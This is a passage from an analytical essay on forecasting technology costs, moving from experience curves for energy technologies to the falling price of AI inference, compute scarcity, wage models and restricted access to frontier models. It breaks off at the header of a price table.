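Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, added a second characteristic, customisation, or how far builders have to adapt each unit to its site or customer. They compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, and argued that complexity and customisation together explain why some got cheaper much faster than others. Engineers can't easily simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so refining it takes years. Customisation limits how much of what they learn on one project applies to the next.

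Geothermal power provides a good test because its plants are mostly far smaller than nuclear reactors. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) covers all 514 plants that began operating between 1950 and 2024, with costs for 206 of them. The learning rate was −20% (90% confidence interval −41% to −3%), meaning that costs rose by a fifth with each doubling of capacity. Mueller and colleagues also interviewed 51 experts, one of whom said that a developer can learn very little from other projects "unless they are right on your doorstep". Rock, water and regulations differ from site to site, and much of what drilling crews learn doesn't reach other crews.

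Results by country support this explanation only in part. The estimated learning rate was +18% in the United States, where projects often share large, uniform rock formations and can hire skilled people from the oil industry, but there is only 70% confidence that the true rate is above zero. The rate was −53% in New Zealand and −36% in Indonesia, mainly because developers had used the best sites first, which would raise costs no matter how simple the plants were.

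A technology's cost seems to depend more on whether manufacturers can copy a finished design without changing it than on how complex the design is. Modern chips are among the most complicated things people make, but a chipmaker copies the same design millions of times. South Korea repeated its reactor designs and its costs fell, while American utilities kept ordering new designs and paid more. A standard design isn't enough if few are built, and Concorde's makers stopped after 20 aircraft, which gave them little chance to learn how to build it more cheaply.

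### Cost floors

Learning can lower only the costs that respond to it. If a share s of today's unit cost goes on things that won't get cheaper, then

lowest possible cost = s × today's cost

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Engineers raised that share more than tenfold, which made the fuel for each unit of electricity much cheaper, but the average has stayed at 32% to 34% since about 1960. Since then, fuel cost has depended mostly on the price of coal, which fluctuates without a long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost, so coal power would become only 60% cheaper even if the plants cost nothing to build or run. By their figures, the price of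 a solar panel fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

In a study of more than a hundred minerals, no price changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot from how much of a product's cost is raw materials and fuel rather than the work of turning them into something useful.

This test separates several cases in the table. For cultivated meat, Humbird's floor of $15 is about 40% of the estimated cost of $37, while ordinary chicken costs about $2 to produce. The ingredients of Cipla's HIV drugs cost about $263 a year, or 2.5% of the American price, and were still getting cheaper. Concorde's fuel use per seat could not fall much without a different aircraft.

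Cost floors have misled forecasters too. Climate modellers had no evidence for the floors they set for solar power, and the limit on Sanger sequencing applied to only one way of reading DNA. The Treasury's forecast was better founded, because every aircraft that flies faster than sound has to overcome the extra drag.

### Prices above unit cost

A high price is a much weaker reason to doubt that a technology will spread than a high production cost per unit. A new competitor can eliminate a seller's margin within months, but engineers may need decades to cut production costs by the same amount. HIV treatment is the clearest example, and solar panels in 2007 are a partial one because a silicon shortage had raised their price.

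Costs and prices are easy to confuse, even in careful research. Lafond and colleagues wanted unit costs for their database but often had to use prices. They warn that this biases the results when companies change their margins over time. For example, if companies sell at a loss early on to win customers, an experience curve fitted to their prices would understate how fast costs were falling.

A low price doesn't prove that a technology will become cheap enough to spread, either. British Airways and Air France paid less for their Concordes than the planes cost to build, and American utilities bought their first reactors below cost. The discounts hid the high costs for a while. Even a product sold without a profit margin may not spread. In 2025, HIV prevention programmes had cheap pills but had lost the staff to hand them out.

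### Cheap rivals and growing demand

How much buyers will pay depends heavily on their alternatives. Concorde's passengers could fly to New York on a 747, and shoppers can buy conventional chicken instead of cultivated chicken. Patients with HIV had no other treatment that would keep them alive, and researchers who needed a whole genome had no substitute for sequencing. Solar panels and batteries are the main exceptions, because they spread despite strong competition from coal, gas and petrol.

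They could do so because their costs fell while their rivals' costs did not. If a technology costs R times as much as its rival, and its cost falls faster by g a year on a logarithmic scale, it catches up after

years = ln R / g

Farmer and Lafond give the example of solar panels that cost three times as much as a rival whose cost has no trend. If the panels' cost falls about 10% a year (a g of 0.10), they catch up in 11 years. If the rival's cost also fell, but half as fast, they would need 22. A cheap rival is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when it keeps improving or when the new technology has stopped improving. Concorde faced both problems, because airlines soon had larger and more efficient subsonic jets and its makers never built an improved version.

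Demand also affects cost. Suppose that each 1% fall in price raises yearly sales by ε%, where ε is what economists call the elasticity of demand. If price follows cost and cost follows the experience curve, cost after t years of production is proportional to

t^(−b / (1 − bε))

The table applies this to a technology with a learning rate of 20%, for which b is 0.322.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Fall in cost between year 2 and year 20 |
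|---|---|
| 0 (sales stay the same) | 52% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 88% |

If the price elasticity of demand were about 3.1, sales would grow exponentially and cost would fall by a constant percentage each year. No product sustains such growth forever, but the calculation shows why forecasters who assume fixed demand also tend to be too pessimistic about cost. Hartree and Jelinek both made this mistake with computing.

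Demand is most likely to grow in this way when each fall in price brings in new buyers. Solar panels were used first on satellites, then for remote equipment, subsidised rooftops and finally power stations. Few travellers would pay Concorde's fares, and a somewhat cheaper supersonic seat would still have cost far more than an ordinary one. Governments can fill gaps in demand, as Germany did for solar power and France for nuclear power, so forecasts about cost often depend partly on political decisions.

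### What a forecaster could have known

The difference between price and unit cost was the easiest factor to check, for both HIV drugs and solar panels. In every case, forecasters could look up a rival's current price but not its future price.

A forecaster can also judge size, complexity and customisation from a design before anyone has built it. Mueller and colleagues asked experts to rate two new kinds of geothermal plant against existing ones. One new kind fractures hot rock to let water through, and the other circulates fluid through a network of sealed wells. The experts thought both designs would be more complex and need about as much customisation, or slightly less. Mueller and colleagues concluded that rapid cost declines worldwide are unlikely. The International Energy Agency, by contrast, has projected that costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035, so actual costs will test the method.

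*The structure of technological learning* shows that people who agree on a learning rate can still reach very different forecasts for machines that make hydrogen from water. The result depends on whether they assume that experience with one design in one country also lowers the cost of other designs elsewhere. Small products can spread faster than large ones, but their growth is particularly hard to project, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*.

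Forecasters could partly work out how low a technology's cost could go. The Treasury's officials and Humbird could both give a physical reason for high costs. It was harder to know whether another method would avoid a limit, as one did in DNA sequencing.

Future demand was the hardest to foresee, because it depended on uses that nobody had invented yet. Moore's approach in 1965 can help even when a forecaster doesn't know how far the cost will fall. It is to ask who would buy the product at half the price, at a tenth and at a hundredth, and whether the buyers at each price would pay for enough production to bring it down to the next.

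### Too few cases and missing failures

Eight decided forecasts are too few to choose between six explanations. Labels assigned to the eight by coin toss would match the outcomes with no more than two exceptions about 14% of the time, and with six sets of such labels, there is a 61% chance that at least one would fit that well. Every explanation above has exceptions, and people who already know the outcomes can easily describe a doubtful case in whatever way suits them. Explanations that also have support from larger samples, such as unit size, therefore deserve more trust than the table alone would justify, but most of the variation in those samples remains unexplained.

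The larger samples are weak in a different way, because they leave out many of the failures. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, crude oil and Brazilian ethanol, because the data didn't show a clear improvement. That was reasonable for a study of how improving technologies improve, but it means a forecaster can't use their results to judge whether a new technology will improve at all. Lafond and colleagues started from the remaining 53 and warned of a strong sample bias, because researchers tend to publish experience curves for products that have them. Many of the products are chemicals from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book.

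Nagy and colleagues' database also leaves out products that fail early, because their records are too short, and products that companies never start making because a forecaster convinced them the cost would be too high. Both kinds would support the sceptics, so the published data probably make forecasts that a technology will stay too expensive look worse than they are.

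## The cost of running advanced AI

AI shares several features with the technologies that sceptics were wrong about. Providers sell it in very small units, nobody has found a cost floor near today's prices, and the companies with the best models can charge more than those models cost to run. Providers also publish their prices, so forecasters can track them directly. The price of reaching a given test score has been falling several-fold a year, while the cost of the best available model has been rising.

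### How fast a given score gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) uses five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess to track the lowest price of reaching a given score over the past three years. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. Coarser evidence suggests that the overall rate has held since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

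One of their examples uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

The price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table shows these comparisons as yearly rates.

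| Technology | AI's price fell faster by a factor of | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 5% |

The cost of running advanced AI has fallen faster than the cost of sequencing did even in its best years, from 2007 to 2011, when the cost of a genome fell about 5.5-fold a year.

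The price of any one level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price initially fell 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later was falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. HIV drug prices followed a similar course over several years. If this explanation is right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, which cannot keep shrinking indefinitely.

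### Why estimates differ

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. AI companies charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged, and fitted this equation to the results:

ln(price) = β0 + β1 · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β2 · t

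Here, s is the model's score as a share of the maximum, and t is time in years. The β1 term accounts for the higher cost of better models. The price of a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
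| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no fall in prices. The interval for mathematics easily includes the 16- to 19-fold fall that Roodman and Bye found, so the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

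Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the dates, because Gundlach and colleagues' prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and so miss the cheap models of 2026. The mix of performance levels matters too, because an average over all levels depends heavily on how many new, difficult ones it includes. On the science test, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but that of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

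An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data up to early 2025, found that prices fell by 9- to 900-fold a year, a much wider range. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year in that study. It compared prices per token, which Gundlach and colleagues consider misleading for *reasoning models*. These models write out long workings before answering, so each token can become cheaper while each answer becomes more expensive. The Epoch study also included far fewer models and began in the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

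### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Cheaper chips explain little of the fall. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) found that the price of a given amount of GPU computing drops by about 30% a year, or by 41% when chips use less precise arithmetic. With a 30% drop, the same money buys only 1.43 times as much computing as it did a year earlier.

To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of computing. The price of reaching a fixed score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing by the hardware trend leaves a little over 3-fold a year for algorithms, including better training data and more efficient model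 designs. For all models together, the price fell 5.3-fold a year in science and 11.7-fold in mathematics, so competition may have contributed a lot to the decline in mathematics but little in science.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the estimate for algorithms relies on two tests and a few open models over a short period. It still gives evidence from inference prices half the weight in its own calculation, because the alternatives are less direct measures of the efficiency of using AI.

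### The rising cost of the best models

The cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, even as old levels of performance became cheaper. For example, if inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes 100 times as much of it, the new best model costs 10 times as much to run as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

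The estimate of 3- to 18-fold is rough, because only five to seven models set a record on each test. Progress depended much more on extra spending for the science questions than in mathematics. On the science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier.

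Rising frontier costs affect how long people with small budgets must wait. Suppose the cost of the best model rises by a factor r each year, and the price of any level already reached falls by a factor f. A buyer with a fixed budget then waits longer for each year's best model than for the previous year's, by

extra wait in years = ln r / ln f

If r is 3 and f is 10, the wait grows by about six months with each year's model. If r is 18 and f is 5, it grows by 1.8 years. The wait grows in both cases even though the models the buyer can already afford keep getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best AI could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

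But budgets can grow. A company may pay ten times as much for a model that does twenty times as much work, so it also matters how the cost of AI compares with the wages of people who could do the same job.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI can handle. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR has found that time horizons grow exponentially. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointed out that this trend leaves out the cost. He proposed the following measure:

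hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / time horizon

If time horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple each year, AI's hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the most capable AI becomes less competitive with people, even as it handles longer tasks. It would then be "the Formula 1 of AI performance", impressive but impractical.

Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against its spending limit per task. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR often keeps running a model well after its performance has levelled off. On each curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

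At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Near the limit of what each model could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expected practical use of AI to lag further and further behind METR's trend. He also cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that the costs of OpenAI's newer models seemed to be estimates based on an older one, o1, and so could be several times too high.

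### What individual tasks cost

A 2026 reply, which Ord commented on in draft, used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks that each model had completed near its time horizon, it divided the cost of the AI by the cost of a person doing the same work. Recent models cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend. At the $120 hourly wage Ord used, that is $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour.

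The main objection to Ord's method is that it divides the spending limit for the most expensive tasks by the length of a shorter task. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, so a few successes on very long tasks can raise it. Suppose a model costs $3 per human-equivalent hour on every task, and it needs to complete some eight-hour tasks before its time horizon reaches two hours. Those tasks cost $24 each, so the spending limit must be at least $24. Dividing $24 by two hours gives $12 an hour, four times the model's hourly cost.

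In METR's data, the gap is larger. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. Across the models in the reply, Ord's approach gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks. Errors that vary so much between models could also create a false trend.

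The reply also tested what would happen if companies would pay only a small fraction of the human cost. Even with a limit of one thirty-second of that cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

This evidence is better than Ord's because it measures what tasks cost, but it probably makes AI look cheaper than it is, because models may succeed mostly on the easier and cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failed attempts raised the cost noticeably for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive. The costs are also estimates, based on total token counts and typical prices. These problems affect the 3% figure more than the trend, so the data give little support to the claim that hourly costs are rising.

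### From $1,000 an hour to $25

Future AI that can do a much wider range of work may still cost far more than a person at first. Suppose it starts at $1,000 per human-equivalent hour, and wide use requires $25, the threshold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose for human-level AI. The cost has to fall 40-fold, which takes

years = ln 40 / ln f

where f is again the factor by which cost falls each year.

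| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years to reach $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's average | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | Top of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 1.6 |
| 5-fold | Bottom of their range | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | 3.4 |
| 1.43-fold | Cheaper hardware alone | 10.3 |

The wait could be even shorter if the price of a new level fell fastest at first. If the yearly rate slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, the cost would reach $25 in about a year. Even starting at $100,000 an hour would add only 1.8 years if the cost fell 13-fold a year, or 2.9 years if it fell 5-fold.

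If the price of running AI keeps falling at recent rates, a starting price far above human wages would keep AI scarce for a few years at most. Anyone who predicts that it will stay scarce for decades has to explain why the decline will slow greatly or why it doesn't apply to the work in question.

### Jobs, checking and subsidies

The trend may not apply to jobs, because a test question has a known answer and comes with all the necessary information, while an employee often has to work out what the task is. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A fixed-performance price cannot be measured until a model reaches that standard, so the countdown in the table has not started for that kind of work. The test measured what AI can do, so it does not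 show that AI will be expensive once it can do more.

Someone also has to check the work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the full price of finished work, including retries and human approval, would fall much more slowly than the price of a test score. A simple calculation supports this. If companies check every attempt and repeat the failures,

cost per completed task = (a + v) / p

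where a is the cost of the AI's attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the share of attempts that succeed. Consider a task that takes a person an hour. Let the AI cost $3.60 per attempt and succeed half the time, and let a $120-an-hour engineer spend 15 minutes checking each result.

| | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $67 |
| AI becomes free | $60 |
| AI succeeds 90% of the time | $37 |
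| Checking takes three minutes | $19 |

Making the AI free reduces the full cost by only about a tenth, because checking has become the main expense, much as interpretation can when sequencing is cheap. Better reliability and faster checking save far more. The full cost should fall fastest for work that is easy to check automatically, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. For other work, checking could limit how far the cost falls, although AI may be able to do part of the checking too.

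Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss. A subsidy that stays the same in proportion to cost does not affect the rate of decline. If every price today were half the true cost, correcting for this would delay the $25 hour by about three months if prices fell 13-fold a year, or five months if they fell 5-fold. Only a growing subsidy could create a false trend, and it would have to grow very large. Roodman and Bye's rate implies a 169-fold fall over two years, so if costs had not changed, companies that began by covering their costs would now be charging 0.6% of them.

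Anthropic's revenue more than covers its whole computing bill, including training, which is also evidence against a subsidy of that size. Some products might still sell below cost, and investors might eventually demand higher prices to cover salaries and research, but those increases would not make AI more expensive to run.

### A million-fold fall in ten years

In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Genewein (2026) predicts a "cognitive industrialization" in which AI produces intellectual work on an industrial scale. According to 快科技's *AI成本或暴降百万倍！* (2026), Genewein projects that an AI task that needs $1 billion of computing today could cost $1,000 in ten years if hardware and software keep improving at recent rates.

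The projection starts from the growth of *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, algorithms become 3 times as efficient, and companies spend 2.5 times as much on hardware. The first two trends together lower the cost of a given task 4.5-fold a year, or 3.4 million-fold in ten years, so the projected million-fold fall allows for a slight slowdown. Higher spending doesn't make a task cheaper, but it lets companies run more AI. With all three trends combined, Genewein expects the effective number of agents at today's level to grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and perhaps more than a billionfold within a decade.

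A million-fold fall is a cautious forecast compared with recent price trends. If prices kept falling at Roodman and Bye's rate of 13-fold a year for ten years, the same billion-dollar task would cost less than a cent. That seems absurd, which shows how little a few years of prices can establish about the next ten. By Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, uncertainty about the trend itself would account for two-thirds of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast based on five years of data.

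Most of the fall in cost that Genewein projects depends on better algorithms. In ten years, the task would cost about $17,000 if only algorithms kept improving, at 3-fold a year, and about $17 million if only hardware kept getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithms is also close to 3-fold a year, but its 90% confidence interval on the science test runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. With Genewein's hardware trend, the task would cost roughly $230,000 after ten years at the low end of that interval and about 9 cents at the high end.

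Algorithms may also improve more slowly if spending slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that algorithmic efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that changes whose benefits don't depend on scale contributed only about 2.6-fold of this. If future gains also depend on scale, companies that can no longer afford much larger models would find fewer such gains.

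Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a thousandfold growth in effective compute by the end of the decade as plausible, but says the current approach might equally reach its "natural" limits by then. In Genewein's essay, the million-fold fall likewise depends on present trends continuing. According to 快科技, the essay lists a lack of training data, diminishing returns from larger models, and shortages of electricity and chips as possible obstacles.

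## Limited computing power and restricted access to AI

AI could stay scarce even if an answer costs almost nothing to produce. Buyers may want more AI than the world's chips can run, and would then bid the price above the cost of running it. The companies that own the best models may also refuse to sell access to them, or charge far more than the models cost to run.

### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

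Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than they are at everything. Noah Smith, an economics writer, republished the essay with clarifications in 2026 on the blog Noahpinion. The argument has four steps:

1. AI needs computing power, and at any moment the world has a limited amount. People can work without it.
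2. Using AI for one job therefore has an *opportunity cost*, which is whatever the same chips could have earned in their best other use.
3. If the best uses are valuable enough, it does not pay to spend chips on lesser ones, even where AI would do them better than a person.
4. As AI makes society richer, people spend more on its best uses. The opportunity cost keeps rising however many chips there are, and people can afford to pay each other well for the remaining work.

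Smith gives the example of a doctor. Suppose a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment and $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The AI is the better doctor, but using it for the appointment gives up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000, so the patient sees the human.

Smith's conclusion holds only if computing power stays expensive, which requires chips to run out before valuable engineering work does. Suppose one appointment with the AI is worth five with the human doctor. Nobody will then pay the doctor more than a fifth of what the AI costs. When a unit of computing power costs $2,000, that limit is $400, so the doctor can earn the full $200. If the price falls to $50, the doctor can earn at most $10.

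Smith cites Rock's law on the rising cost of chip factories as evidence that limited computing power will restrict access to AI. This is weak evidence, because computing became far cheaper even as the factories became more expensive.

Smith says well-paid work is possible but not certain. People need energy too, so if energy were the main limit on AI, AI owners could outbid everyone else for fuel and even food. In the 2026 clarifications, Smith favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

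### Whether wages would hold up

Economists call the principle behind Smith's argument *comparative advantage*: producers gain by specialising in the work for which they give up least. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that the principle doesn't guarantee a wage anyone could live on. Barnett starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

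Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour and K capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

AI that can do any job adds to labour, L. Because a is less than 1, extra labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, ten times as much labour with the same capital cuts the wage by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage stays the same. But the supply of land is fixed, so if land accounts for a tenth of production, with a still at 0.6 and b at 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by 21%.

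Better technology could outweigh this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but not forever. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Low wages need not mean poverty, because people also receive income from investments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this point in *Life after work* and expect full automation to leave most people much better off, but that outcome depends on who owns the investments.

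Barnett's forecast requires AI to become plentiful enough to flood the labour market, so it contradicts the claim that AI will stay scarce.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models what happens to wages when AI can do every job but needs computing power for each one. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. The model separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which does not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, and arts and crafts are probably supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, while people keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

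For people whose most demanding work AI also does,

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

People in supplementary work earn less than this, since otherwise someone would automate their jobs.

Total wages end up at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI and go back to producing what they used to. This proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. It fails if workers in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy, as in the situation Barnett describes.

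Wages nonetheless shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, the computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people, so computing power is extremely scarce compared with the amount needed to replace all workers.

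Computing power may not stay scarce for long. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Restrepo's total for the world's computers comes from an estimate for early 2023. If it grew at the same rate, it would match eight billion brains in 9 to 13 years, between 2032 and 2036. The scarcity could end sooner for work that AI can do with far fewer operations than a brain.

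Restrepo and Smith also disagree about the price of computing power. In Restrepo's basic model, when chips are the limiting factor, the value of a unit of computing power falls as chips accumulate and then levels off, so wages level off too. Wages keep rising only in an extended version where AI also does scientific research, and even there they rise more slowly than output.

Restrepo describes two routes to such an economy. If chips are the limit, companies automate the tasks that need the least computing first, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are the limit, companies automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages can drop suddenly. Present evidence suggests that algorithms are the limit. If scarce chips were protecting jobs, AI would cost about as much as the people it could replace, but on software tasks that recent models completed, they cost about 3% as much as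 a person.

### Supply and demand for computing power

The table gives recent growth rates from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Epoch AI's chip data and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power, year to November 2026 | 2.6-fold |
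| Capacity to run AI agents, same year | 4.6-fold |
| Tokens that users want, rough estimate from May 2026 | 10-fold |

Capacity for agents grew faster than computing power because it often depends more on the speed of memory and of the links between chips than on the speed of arithmetic. To write each token, chips have to read the model from memory, along with a record of the text so far. That record is large for agents because they work on long tasks.

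*Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated how many tokens a second Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The total ranged from 500 million for very long requests to 20 billion for short ones. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, but demand was growing faster, so the ratio of demand to supply was rising almost threefold a year. These ranges allow for anything from demand already eight times supply to supply a hundred times demand, a surplus that would last a little over four years at that rate.

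Demand can't keep growing this much faster than supply for long unless prices fall. If people bought ten times as many tokens each year at constant prices, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would pass US national income in early 2029.

According to Epoch AI, shortages of high-speed memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, limited supply in 2025, rather than a shortage of the processors themselves. Electricity could also become a limit, though Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. The brief silicon shortage in solar panel manufacturing showed that shortages of parts are a poor basis for forecasts of lasting scarcity.

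Better algorithms also let existing chips do more work. If they make models about three times as efficient each year, as price data suggest, capacity for agents at a given level of ability grows about 14-fold a year, faster than the estimated demand. A shortage would then mostly affect the newest and largest models. Epoch AI likewise expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that soon match today's best.

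### What buyers paid in 2026

The average price American firms paid for AI fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* by Ramp, which runs a platform that companies use to manage their spending. Prices should have risen if computing power were becoming scarcer.

The average can fall because companies cut prices or because customers switch to cheaper models, and both happened. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, and some firms made cheaper models the default for their staff. Smith's argument predicts part of this, since firms are saving the expensive models for valuable work, but they are giving the rest of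 the work to cheaper AI rather than to people.

Token prices can overstate the savings, though. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 21,024 posted prices, found that reasoning models had kept the prices buyers paid flat even as token rates fell. Prices for top models also moved in both directions. OpenAI charged about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 in the spring and $50 for its best model, GPT-6 Astra, in the autumn, while Anthropic lowered its top price.

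Signs of a shortage appeared in the spring. In April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, and charged them by the token instead. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, as writing, "Capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully." Anthropic also reduced quotas at peak hours, and in June it gave subscribers access to a new model in stages because it expected high demand.

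The price cuts came later, in August. Spending still reached a new peak in October, up 1.65% from September, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Chips were still scarce in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. AI companies can cut prices to win customers from each other even when chips are scarce.

Limited computing power therefore supports a narrow forecast that the newest models, and very large numbers of agents, may stay too expensive for people whose work is worth less than the most valuable uses of the same chips. That could last a few years, or longer if governments cap data centres. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Users elsewhere can rent chips or pay to use models over the internet, but they depend on foreign suppliers continuing to sell to them.

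### Models that companies hold back

Anthropic sells its most capable models in two versions. Fable is open to everyone, with safeguards, while Mythos has gone only to vetted customers. In September 2026 these were partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). One reason for caution is that Mythos wrote a working attack on a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies. In May, Google DeepMind announced a system called AI Co-Mathematician but did not release it.

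The prices below come from Quartz (2026), Axios, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, and Epoch AI.

| Model, 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million output tokens |
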